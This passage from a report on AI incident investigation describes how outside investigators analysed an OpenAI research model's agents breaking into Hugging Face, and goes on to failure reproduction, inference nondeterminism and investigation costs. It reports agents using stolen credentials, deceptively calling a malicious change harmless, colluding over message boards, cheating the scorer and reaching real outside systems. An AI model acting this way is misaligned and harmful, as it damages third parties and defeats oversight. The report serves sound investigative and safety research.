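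The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. In a typical search, the model read every transcript in sections, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as an agent considering whether to alert a human. It marked relevant passages and rated each from 1 to 5. Another agent then studied the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote a report. The investigators also read parts of the underlying text themselves. They ran twelve such searches over the full set.

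The work used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The rate limit mattered as much as the credits. OpenAI first allowed the team 40 million tokens a minute, then 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. At the lowest rate, reading 2.6 billion tokens once would take 65 minutes, and twelve searches would take 13 hours, much of a two-day visit. At the highest rate, the twelve searches would take less than an hour and a half.

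Reading the results then became the bottleneck. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from several of their searches, including those on large joint projects and on how the agents organised themselves into teams.

The agents also made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten examples, of which only three to six were genuine. The share of agents showing an interest in tampering also depended on the definition used. It was 20% under a narrow definition and about 50% under a looser one.

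A person can often catch such errors by checking a sample, but bias in the summaries is harder to detect. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had described the change as harmless. The analysis agent did not make clear that this description was deceptive. The team asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

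GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might have been reluctant to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, could have run on OpenAI's own computers and avoided that problem. It would still have had some of the weaknesses of AI analysis, so people would have needed to check its findings too.

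Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but say that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in six days. Both statements seem right, and together they suggest treating the AI's work as a way to find passages for people to read. The report's claims about single, quoted events are stronger than its claims that something was rare or absent, which depend on searches that may have missed examples.

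### Finding the step where a run failed

Benchmark results suggest that automated analysis is hard even on much smaller cases. In 2025 a group led by researchers at Penn State and Duke published Who&When, a collection of failed runs from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. Human annotators marked the decisive error in each run, meaning the earliest step where a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%.

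The company Patronus AI published a related test, TRAIL, the same year. It contains 148 agent runs with 841 errors marked by people. The best model tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified both the type and the location of an error only 11% of the time. That result is more than a year old, and current models would probably do much better. But the Hugging Face investigators used a far stronger model and still found its judgement poor, so an investigator should not accept an automated diagnosis without reading the step in question.

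The idea of a decisive error also fits the Hugging Face case badly. The collaboration might well have gone ahead without the agent that posted the first message on the main board, even though that agent seems an obvious candidate, because other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier. When hundreds of agents are looking for the same thing, correcting one agent's mistake may change nothing. It is more useful to identify the conditions they shared, such as impossible tasks and a service that let them communicate.

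### The model they could not run

The investigators could not query the research model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted its weights and withdrawn access even from its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just helped break into another company, but it meant the investigators could study only what the model had already done.

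Their answer about the role of the test shows what that cost. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Per task, an unsolved one was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

Many agents also wrote in their reasoning that their task was impossible, and then looked for a way to cheat. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks contributed. But it cannot show how the same model would have behaved if every task had been solvable, or whether an instruction to stop when stuck would have prevented the attack. Answering those questions requires an experiment.

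OpenAI later ran one experiment of this kind, using a test it built to measure how often a model attacks surrounding systems during ExploitGym tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. It does not name the model tested, so it is unclear how far the result applies to the model that led the attack.

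### The view from Hugging Face

Hugging Face had to investigate without knowing who had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company gave more than 17,000 recorded events to AI agents, which put together a timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. METR and Redwood had the same problem inside OpenAI, and OpenAI gave them versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity filters. An investigator without such access or a capable model ready to run locally could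 spend the first days after an attack trying to get a usable model.

The company published a fuller reconstruction on 29 July. It covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July (figures quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The company recovered the actions from logs on an outside computer used in the attack. It describes the attacker as a single "agent" that wanted to steal the solutions to the test.

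Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents' main aim was to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Stolen answers would have been of little use to most of the agents, because they could already produce the flags. The agents' chains of thought and the messages they exchanged at the time support this conclusion. So does the order of events, since the agents had the flags days before they attacked Hugging Face.

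Hugging Face's inference was reasonable given the evidence it had. A download of private test data looks the same whether the agent is looking for the answers or for clues about the scoring. The company could establish in detail what the attackers did to its systems, which it needed to know to repair them. Only OpenAI held the records investigators needed to learn why the attackers did it and that hundreds of agents were involved.

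### What OpenAI could add

Unlike the outside team, OpenAI had access to its training records. Its technical report covers events from the spring to late July and draws on a search of millions of past training and testing runs. The company found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during one of the training runs behind the research model. Some had received high scores after cheating, which reinforced the behaviour. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also became more common during that run.

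The report also includes facts that reflect poorly on OpenAI. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and they decided not to stop it. OpenAI used monitors to read chains of thought elsewhere but did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

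Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Checking OpenAI's report was outside the scope of METR and Redwood's work. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, and that its report has less technical detail than Hugging Face's and no code. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to steal solutions, which is closer to Hugging Face's account of the motive than to METR's. However, the summary OpenAI published the same day acknowledges that most of the agents already had the correct flag.

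### Anthropic searches its own records

The incident led Anthropic to search its old logs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI's announcement, reports three occasions on which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). That is about one incident per 47,000 records, so reading a sample would probably have missed them.

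Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later search of recent internal tests of unreleased models, including tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The search found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox, the closed environment in which tests run. It found that models had taken advantage of mistakes in how staff had set up the sandbox, but without compromising any outside system.

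Anthropic also built a classifier that screens tests while they run. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It covers only those behaviours, so the company would still need old transcripts to find others.

The two searches show the value of keeping transcripts even when a run appears to have gone well. They also show how much a company's findings depend on what it looks for. The search of cybersecurity tests found break-ins at outside organisations, while the wider search, which also looked for faults in the sandbox, found mistakes in Anthropic's own set-up.

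### How independent was it?

Calls for outside scrutiny began within days of OpenAI's announcement. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports demands that the company explain, among other things, how the model had rationalised its behaviour. METR and Redwood answered that question, but the terms on which they did so are open to objection.

OpenAI asked for the investigation, chose the period it covered and controlled what data the investigators saw. The investigators could request records but not search the company's systems. The period left out the first message boards in May and the week after 13 July, when agents took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

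METR took no payment, and the free credits look like a minor concern because METR used them for the analysis itself. Its need for good relations with AI companies matters more. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this concern affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. A reader can accept that and still suspect that an investigator with a legal right to the records would have written some passages differently.

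The investigators had some leverage because they could say publicly how limited their evidence was. On 3 August they asked OpenAI either to supply broader data or to let them publish sooner, with clear warnings about what might be missing. OpenAI chose earlier publication. In their next draft, the investigators warned that the selected transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity. Five days later OpenAI confirmed the problem and invited them back to study a fuller set.

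Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent and say OpenAI readily answered their questions while its own investigation was still under way. They had the raw chains of thought and could speak with nine OpenAI researchers, whereas Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack without either. The extra transcripts also let them correct a basic misunderstanding. During their first two visits, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

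## Running the system again to reproduce the failure

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not run the research model that had led it. An investigator who has a working copy of a model can try to replay a failure or reproduce it. In a replay, the investigator feeds the recorded inputs to the same model version under the same settings and checks whether the output matches the record. In a reproduction, the investigator runs the model repeatedly to see whether the same kind of failure happens again. If a chatbot told a patient to stop taking a prescribed medicine, a successful replay would produce the same sentence, while a reproduction would only need to produce the same dangerous advice in some form.

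An exact match on a long answer is strong evidence that the investigator has the right model, prompt and settings. But the investigator can learn how often the failure happens and what would prevent it only by running the system repeatedly. Exact replay of a commercial model is also rarely possible today.

### Why the same input can give different output

Some of the variation is deliberate, because at any temperature above zero the serving software picks each token with a random draw. It generates the draws from a starting number called a seed, so an investigator who has the seed can repeat them. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the random draws. The same model can give different answers even at temperature zero.

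The rest of the variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504:

$$(65{,}504 - 65{,}504) + 1 = 1, \qquad 65{,}504 + (-65{,}504 + 1) = 0.$$

The second sum is zero because the format cannot store −65,503 and rounds it back to −65,504. A language model adds up a great many numbers for each token, and a GPU (the type of chip that runs most models) splits this work among many small processors. If the split changes, the last digits of the result change too.

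Usually this makes no difference to the text, but it does when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. After that word, the two runs were continuing different texts. For *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but most diverged quickly after the first difference.

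How busy a server is can affect a customer's answer, because providers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the GPU software splits the additions differently for different batch sizes. In September 2025, Horace He argued on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, that this is the main reason commercial services give varying answers. The post explains that the batch size keeps changing with server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test from the same post in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts.

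The difference may only change the phrasing of a chatbot's answer, but it can lead an agent to take a different action. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) varied only the batch around 188 test queries and found that the model made a different tool call for two of them.

Hardware has a larger effect. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at temperature zero. Depending on the model and the test, the models produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types for between 31% and 100% of the problems. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service designed for exact repetition, reports a 100% match between machines with the same type of GPU and 0% between Nvidia's A100 and H100.

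Cooper and colleagues' measurements also show why long outputs almost never match. At about 1% of positions, the most probable token was less than 11% more probable than the runner-up. A change of GPU type typically shifted the ratio between the two by about 6%. That puts roughly 0.6% of positions within reach of a flip, and in half of those the shift goes the wrong way to cause one, which leaves about 0.3%. The chance of at least one flip in $L$ tokens is then

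$$1-(1-0.003)^L,$$

or 59% after 300 tokens and 95% after 1,000. An agent's transcript can run to millions.

### Making the output repeatable

He's post came with replacement GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property known as batch invariance. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a new mode built on these routines for SGLang, a popular program for serving open models. In 50 trials, SGLang's normal mode gave as many as 18 different outputs where there should have been one, and the new mode always gave one. The new mode was 34% slower than the normal mode on average, compared with a 61.5% slowdown for Thinking Machines' version.

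The slowdown could also affect customers who had not asked for repeatable answers. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang, the server's output fell by 56% if one of them needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines. Their alternative generates text at full speed, rechecks it in blocks of fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

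The slowdown has shrunk considerably since then. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batch-invariant routines with minimal overhead in a leading open model. *Detent* (2026) describes a system that runs at close to normal speed and addresses a gap in the earlier routines, which fixed the order of addition within each routine but still let the batch influence which routine ran. Qi and colleagues' method adds only 0.5–0.8% to response times because it protects only selected requests. Both runs must use the same batch size to match exactly. Cooper and colleagues also removed nearly all of the differences in output between GPU types. With their routines, the text matched on all three types in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, and in the twelfth only 0.08% of problems differed.

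Speed is therefore becoming a weak excuse for not offering repeatable output, at least for agents that move money or delete data. But the provider must already have the repeatable mode on when the failure happens. An investigator who switches it on later will get the same answer every time, but it may not be the answer the customer received.

A provider can also keep its software unchanged and record what made each run different. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary serving software gave bit-for-bit identical results when the GPU type, weights, software versions, division of work among chips and batch size were all the same. A company should freeze most of these anyway. Batch size is the exception because it changes constantly, but recording it takes only one number per step. The content of other users' requests never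 affected the result, so an investigator would not need their conversations. On servers that mix new and ongoing requests in one batch, the log would also need to include the length of each request.

Output can sometimes vary even with everything fixed. In Cankaya's tests, this happened with one model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, because one of its routines added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Qi and colleagues found the same problem in a default component on H100 chips, where the same request, run four times with no others in the batch, could produce two different texts.

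An investigator may not need the original type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates four types of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor, including their rounding. In a test on one block of a small Qwen model, all 71 million intermediate values matched the GPU's. Badash and colleagues achieved the same for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's computation. Emulation is far slower than running the model on a GPU, but that matters little when checking a single disputed answer.

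### Scoring the recorded text

Investigators can avoid most of these difficulties by running the recorded input and output through a candidate model instead of generating new text. They then compute the probability the model assigns to each recorded token. Because each probability is based on the recorded text, a near-tie at token 40 doesn't affect token 41. The model also processes the whole text at once, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

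Their method makes the test stricter by using the original seed. At each position, the investigator adds the recorded random draw to the model's scores and sees which token would have won. If it is the token in the log, the gap is zero. If not, the gap is

$$\delta = \text{score of the winning token} - \text{score of the recorded token}.$$

The investigator averages the gap over many tokens and compares it with the average from runs known to be genuine. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly with the right model. A slightly altered model also often matched on more than 95%, so a single token is very weak evidence of which model was used.

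The method needed about 300 tokens to distinguish a model compressed to four bits per weight from the original almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a smaller change, lower precision in the model's working memory. With one of the three models, the standard version of the test could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the genuine runs came from a mixture of hardware. The tests can also detect faults outside the weights, such as a bug that makes the software pick one token in a hundred almost at random.

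Without the seed, an investigator can still use the plain probability of each token, as in the comparison of two stored versions described earlier. This can take five to ten times as much text as a test that uses the seed, and it is easier to fool. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its average token probability matched the original's, the plain test did little better than chance at telling the two models apart.

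*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tests whether another model has replaced the one the provider claims to be using in a conversation. The test generates four new answers for each recorded turn and compares them with the recorded one. After four turns, it caught 89–95% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 2–7% of honest sessions. The choice of score determines what the test detects. A trained classifier mostly ignored changes such as a new system prompt or a different temperature, whereas token probabilities were sensitive to the exact configuration. That sensitivity would help an investigator find out whether a routine update caused the failure, but it could lead to a false accusation in a dispute about whether the provider used the advertised model at all.

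Checks of this kind already work outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training run spread over computers owned by different people, in which each computer submitted a compact record of the model's internal values and a trusted machine recomputed them. Such records need far less text than token checks do, but a dishonest operator could write any text, run the correct model over it and submit genuine values. The values show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it.

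All of these methods need a trusted copy of the model, or at least the ability to sample from one. They also test only where the text came from. A perfect match shows that version 4 recommended the fraudulent product, but it doesn't explain why.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose that a failure occurs with probability $p$ in each run and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

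$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing it, an investigator needs the smallest whole number $n$ that satisfies

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| True failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Rates near the bottom of the table still matter. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs and handles a million runs a day fails about 100 times a day.

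The same formula applies when an investigator checks logged answers. *IMMACULATE* (2026) presents an audit that, from a single request, has a more than 40% chance of detecting a substituted model and at least a 1.3% chance of detecting a compressed one. It wrongly flags an honest provider in fewer than one request in 100,000. Checking six requests is therefore enough for a 95% chance of detecting a substituted model, and checking 229 is enough for a compressed one.

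If $n$ runs produce no failure at all, the investigator can turn the formula round and look for the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a failure doesn't occur in 3,000 runs, its rate is probably below one in 1,000. In the Replit rebuild, Wang and colleagues saw no harm in 15 sessions once the tests used a temporary database. If the harm had still occurred half the time, the chance of seeing none in 15 sessions would have been about one in 33,000, so the change clearly helped. But the upper limit on the remaining rate is 18%, which would be unacceptable for an agent that can wipe a live database.

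These figures are too optimistic when the runs are not independent. At temperature zero, or with the same seed, 1,000 runs may be nearly identical. If runs share a database, a deletion in one can change what later runs find. An agent may carry notes from one run to the next in its memory. A provider may also update the model partway through, so that the earlier and later runs test different systems.

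Testing only a few scenarios can make an investigator too confident that a failure is rare. Suppose an investigator writes 30 versions of a customer's request, runs each 100 times and sees no failure. If the failure depends much more on the wording than on chance, the investigator has effectively made 30 observations rather than 3,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%. This is a realistic worry because differences between rebuilt incidents accounted for most of the variation in Wang and colleagues' results. An investigator with a fixed budget should usually try more versions of the situation and run each one fewer times.

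### Rebuilding an agent's surroundings

With a chatbot, the investigator mainly has to restore the text the model received. An agent also acts on files, databases and websites, so the investigator has to rebuild them too:

- Files and databases are the easiest. The investigator restores a snapshot from just before the run and starts every new run from a fresh copy, so that no run inherits damage from the one before.
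- For tools, a stand-in program can return the recorded reply whenever the agent repeats a recorded call.
- Websites and online services usually need a simulation that can respond to new requests and remember what the agent has done. A simulated shop has to keep track of the cart.

Even a change of date can spoil the comparison. The standard prompt template for one of the models Cooper and colleagues tested inserts the current date. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the new date caused up to 37.6% of the problems to produce different text on different GPU types when the text would otherwise have matched. Anyone who hadn't checked the prompt could have blamed the hardware. The rebuilt environment therefore needs the original date and time, along with the agent's permissions and the limits on its time and tools.

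The investigator must also cut the environment off from the outside world. An agent that sent a real payment the first time may try to send another, and test agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have reached other organisations' systems.

Recorded replies work only while the agent makes the same requests as in the original run. Suppose that in the original run a customer-service agent searched for "refund policy", and in the new run it searches for "returns policy". The log has no reply to that search. The stand-in program could return the nearest recorded reply, but that might be wrong for the new query. A simulation could make up a plausible reply, but then part of the result depends on whoever wrote the simulation. Or the investigator could stop the run.

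Stopping a run when it leaves the recorded path is the most honest choice, but it can bias the failure count. Suppose the investigator stops 60 of 100 runs for this reason, and 20 of the remaining 40 end in the failure. The failure rate is 50% among the completed runs, but across all 100 it could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the stopped runs would have failed, to 80%, if all of them would have. The investigator should report both limits and the number of stopped runs.

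Some differences between the original run and the rerun don't matter, since an agent can reach the same result with a differently worded search. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) cites a method by Zhou that compares the meaning of the tool calls in the two runs rather than their exact text. Someone then has to decide how different two calls must be to count as a real difference, preferably before seeing the results.

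Reproducing a rare failure takes much less computing power if the investigator starts partway through the run. The investigator restores the files and the model's context from just before the harmful step, then runs the agent from there many times. Suppose an agent gets into a dangerous situation in 1% of its runs, and causes harm in 20% of those. If the investigator starts from the beginning, harm occurs in 0.2% of runs, so it takes 1,497 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Starting from the dangerous situation, it takes 14. These shorter runs show how the agent behaves in the dangerous situation, but not how often it gets there.

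### Changing one thing at a time

Once the failure recurs at a measurable rate, the investigator can look for its cause by changing one element and keeping everything else the same. This applies the definition of cause introduced at the start, which is the difference in the rate of harm with and without the suspected hazard.

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case of the financial adviser, the firm might suspect that a retrieved document led its assistant to recommend the fraudulent product. An investigator could test this by restoring the context of one bad recommendation and running it 200 times, then replacing the document with a harmless one of similar length and running it another 200 times. Deleting the document would be a worse test because it shortens the context, and the retrieval software might fill the gap with something else.

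Suppose the assistant recommends the product in 60 runs with the suspect document and 4 with the harmless one. The document's estimated effect is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{60}{200}-\frac{4}{200} = 28 \text{ percentage points},$$

with a margin of error of about 7 points. The investigator can go on to restore the document one paragraph at a time until the passage responsible is clear.

In the original scenario, the firm finds that the document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, while the provider blames poisoned fine-tuning data. Both can be right if the planted training examples taught the model to react to a phrase in the document. Testing that possibility takes four sets of runs. These numbers are invented to show what it would look like:

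| Model | Suspect document | Harmless document |
|---|---|---|
| With the firm's fine-tuning | 60 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Without it | 6 of 200 | 3 of 200 |

The document has a large effect on the fine-tuned model and no clear effect on the provider's standard model. A firm that tested the document only on the standard model would wrongly clear it.

An investigator can make the opposite mistake when either of two causes is enough to produce the failure. If the store contains two corrupted documents, replacing only one may change nothing, so an investigator who tests them separately may wrongly rule out both. It therefore helps to replace every suspected document at once and then restore the originals one by one.

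Detecting small effects takes many runs. An investigator needs about 430 runs with a change and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the change cuts the failure rate from 10% to 5%. Testing many elements also produces false alarms. If an investigator tests 20 harmless elements and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, on average one will appear to cause the failure. Investigators should retest any element that appears to matter with new runs.

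Some causes in Ezell and colleagues' framework are easier to test this way than others. A deployer can change the wording of the task, a tool or the system prompt in minutes. But to test the effect of particular training data, a provider may have to train another version of the model without it.

### When the failure does not come back

If repeated runs don't reproduce a failure, they set an upper limit on the failure rate, but only under the conditions of the test. For example, if a company claims that a particular web page makes its agent fail half the time, 30 runs with that page without a failure are strong evidence against the claim.

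Failing to reproduce the original failure does not show that it never happened or has since been fixed. The failure may be too rare to appear in the number of runs performed. The provider may be serving a different version under the same name, or the rebuilt environment may lack the file or error message that triggered the failure. An investigator can test for some of these problems by trying to reproduce the agent's ordinary behaviour from the same logs. If the rebuilt system cannot reproduce that either, its failure to reproduce the accident means very little.

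The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave several models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Models have become much more capable since then and are probably better at this now. Rebuilt environments contain many clues, such as invented company names, empty inboxes and a payment service that approves everything. A model that recognised them might behave more carefully than it would with a real customer, and the investigator would underestimate the danger. The investigator could also overestimate it, because an agent that believes nothing is real might delete files it would otherwise have left alone.

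The model is less likely to suspect a test if the rerun starts from the recorded context, since everything it has read up to that point comes from the real event. Investigators can also search the new chains of thought for remarks about being tested and compare the failure rate in runs with and without them. The absence of such remarks is weak evidence that the model didn't suspect a test, because a model can respond to a clue without mentioning it. A better check is to make the environment more realistic in steps, for example by filling an empty inbox with ordinary mail, and see whether the failure rate changes.

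A successful reproduction shows that the system can fail in this way, and a one-change test can show what makes it fail in the laboratory, but the original failure may have had a different cause. If a planted document and a badly worded system prompt can each make the adviser recommend the fraudulent product, only the log of the original run can show which of them was in the context.

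## The computing power a replication needs and who supplies it

An investigator who wants a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one in 1,000 runs needs 2,995 runs, as calculated earlier. If each run uses a million tokens and the provider charges $10 per million, the runs cost about $30,000, which most regulators could afford. Other parts of an investigation can cost far less or far more. The table compares the costs of four jobs, assuming the same token price and a rent of $3 per GPU-hour (one GPU running for one hour).

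| Job | What drives the cost | Example | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing logs | Length of the logs, times the number of searches | 12 searches of 1,300 transcripts of 2 million tokens each | $312,000 |
| Rerunning the model through an API | Number of runs, times tokens per run | 2,995 runs of a million tokens | $30,000 |
| Hosting the weights | GPUs needed to hold the model, times hours | 32 GPUs for 54 hours | $5,200 |
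| Repeating the training | Parameters used per token, times training tokens | One full training run of a large model | $25 million |

### Reading logs and rerunning the model

The first estimate is close to the roughly $400,000 in credits that Wijk and colleagues used on the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face itself had much less to read. If its 17,000 recorded events averaged 1,000 tokens each, one AI search through all of them would cost about $170.

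Rerunning a model takes much more computing power when the failure is rarer or the run is longer. The times below assume that the provider's limit on tokens per minute is the only constraint. They are based on the lowest and highest limits OpenAI gave the outside investigators.

| Failure rate | Tokens per run | Cost | Time at 40 million a minute | Time at 400 million a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
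| 1 in 100 | 1 million | $3,000 | 7.5 minutes | 45 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | $30,000 | 75 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | $300,000 | 12.5 hours | 75 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | $300,000 | 12.5 hours | 75 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | $3 million | 5.2 days | 12.5 hours |

The shortest times are unrealistic because an agent has to finish one step before it starts the next. A run with 200 model calls of ten seconds each takes 33 minutes, even if thousands of other runs happen at the same time.

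Investigators can also easily underestimate how many tokens a run uses. The long agent run used earlier to estimate storage contains 210,000 tokens of text, but the model receives 22.1 million in total. At the full price for every token, 2,995 such runs would cost $662,000. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed and kept in memory. A 90% discount on that text would reduce the bill to about $72,000. Investigators should therefore budget from the provider's billing records for the original run, not from the length of its transcript.

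Finding the cause of a failure usually takes more runs than reproducing it once. If an investigator tests 20 suspected elements with 430 runs each, and compares them all with one set of 430 unchanged runs, the total is 9,030 runs. That would cost about $90,000 if each run used a million tokens. Starting each run from just before the harmful step would cost less.

### Hosting the weights

An investigator may have to run the weights directly if the provider has retired the version from its API, or if the API hides the settings that matter. The minimum number of GPUs depends on memory. The trillion-parameter model used earlier takes up two terabytes, and a widely used type of GPU has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill

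$$\frac{10^{12} \times 2}{80 \times 10^{9}} = 25 \text{ GPUs}.$$

Servers usually hold eight GPUs, so the investigator would need four servers, with 32 GPUs in total. That leaves 560 gigabytes of memory for the contexts of the runs in progress. If each run needs 10 gigabytes and lasts an hour, the servers can handle 56 runs at a time and finish all 2,995 in 54 hours. A single newer server with eight of Nvidia's 288-gigabyte chips could hold the same model, with about 300 gigabytes to spare.

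The model would also fit on a single older server if each parameter were stored in 4 bits. But if the provider served it at 16 bits per parameter, the compressed copy is a different system and may fail at a different rate. The investigator should use the provider's number format, even if that means renting more hardware.

The staff cost more than the GPUs. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, puts the full cost of a technical employee in government at about $350,000 a year. If two engineers need a month to get the provider's serving software working on unfamiliar machines, their time costs about $58,000, eleven times the cost of renting the GPUs. The work could take much longer if the provider uses another kind of chip. Google, for example, runs its Gemini models on processors of its own design.

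### Repeating part of the training

Retraining a whole large model without the suspected data is out of reach for a public investigator. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose the trillion-parameter model uses 100 billion and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter in use and each token, so the total is

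$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations}.$$

A GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would need 8.3 million hours, which is the basis for the $25 million in the first table. The largest models probably take more than ten times as much. A fair comparison needs at least two training runs, one with the suspected data and one without. Two runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models, so the investigator would want several of each.

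An investigator can start much more cheaply by running the same test on different checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training, to find out when the behaviour appeared. If there are 100 checkpoints and the behaviour stays once it has appeared, the investigator can test the middle one, halve the range each time, and find the first checkpoint that shows the behaviour in seven tests. If a test takes 100 runs of a million tokens each, all seven cost about $7,000. This works best for the later stages of training, because an early checkpoint may be unable to follow instructions.

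The date alone doesn't identify the cause, since several things may have changed at once. But the investigator can return to the last checkpoint before the change and repeat only the next stretch of training, with and without the suspected cause. If that stretch is 1% of the whole, each version takes 83,000 GPU-hours and costs about $250,000. Training needs more memory than running a model, commonly around 16 bytes per parameter, so each version would need at least 200 of the 80-gigabyte GPUs. With 200, it would take about 17 days.

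The obvious experiment on OpenAI's research model would be to repeat the stretch of training that rewarded cheating, but with a scorer that doesn't reward it. An outsider would need OpenAI's checkpoints, training tasks and scoring code to do this.

Fine-tuning is cheap enough to repeat many times. If the financial adviser's provider fine-tuned its model on 10 million tokens, the computation would take about four GPU-hours, or about $13. The provider could train ten versions with the suspected examples and ten without them for less than $300, plus the cost of keeping enough GPUs ready to hold the model. An investigator could therefore afford to settle by experiment the main dispute in that case, which is whether poisoned data caused the steering.

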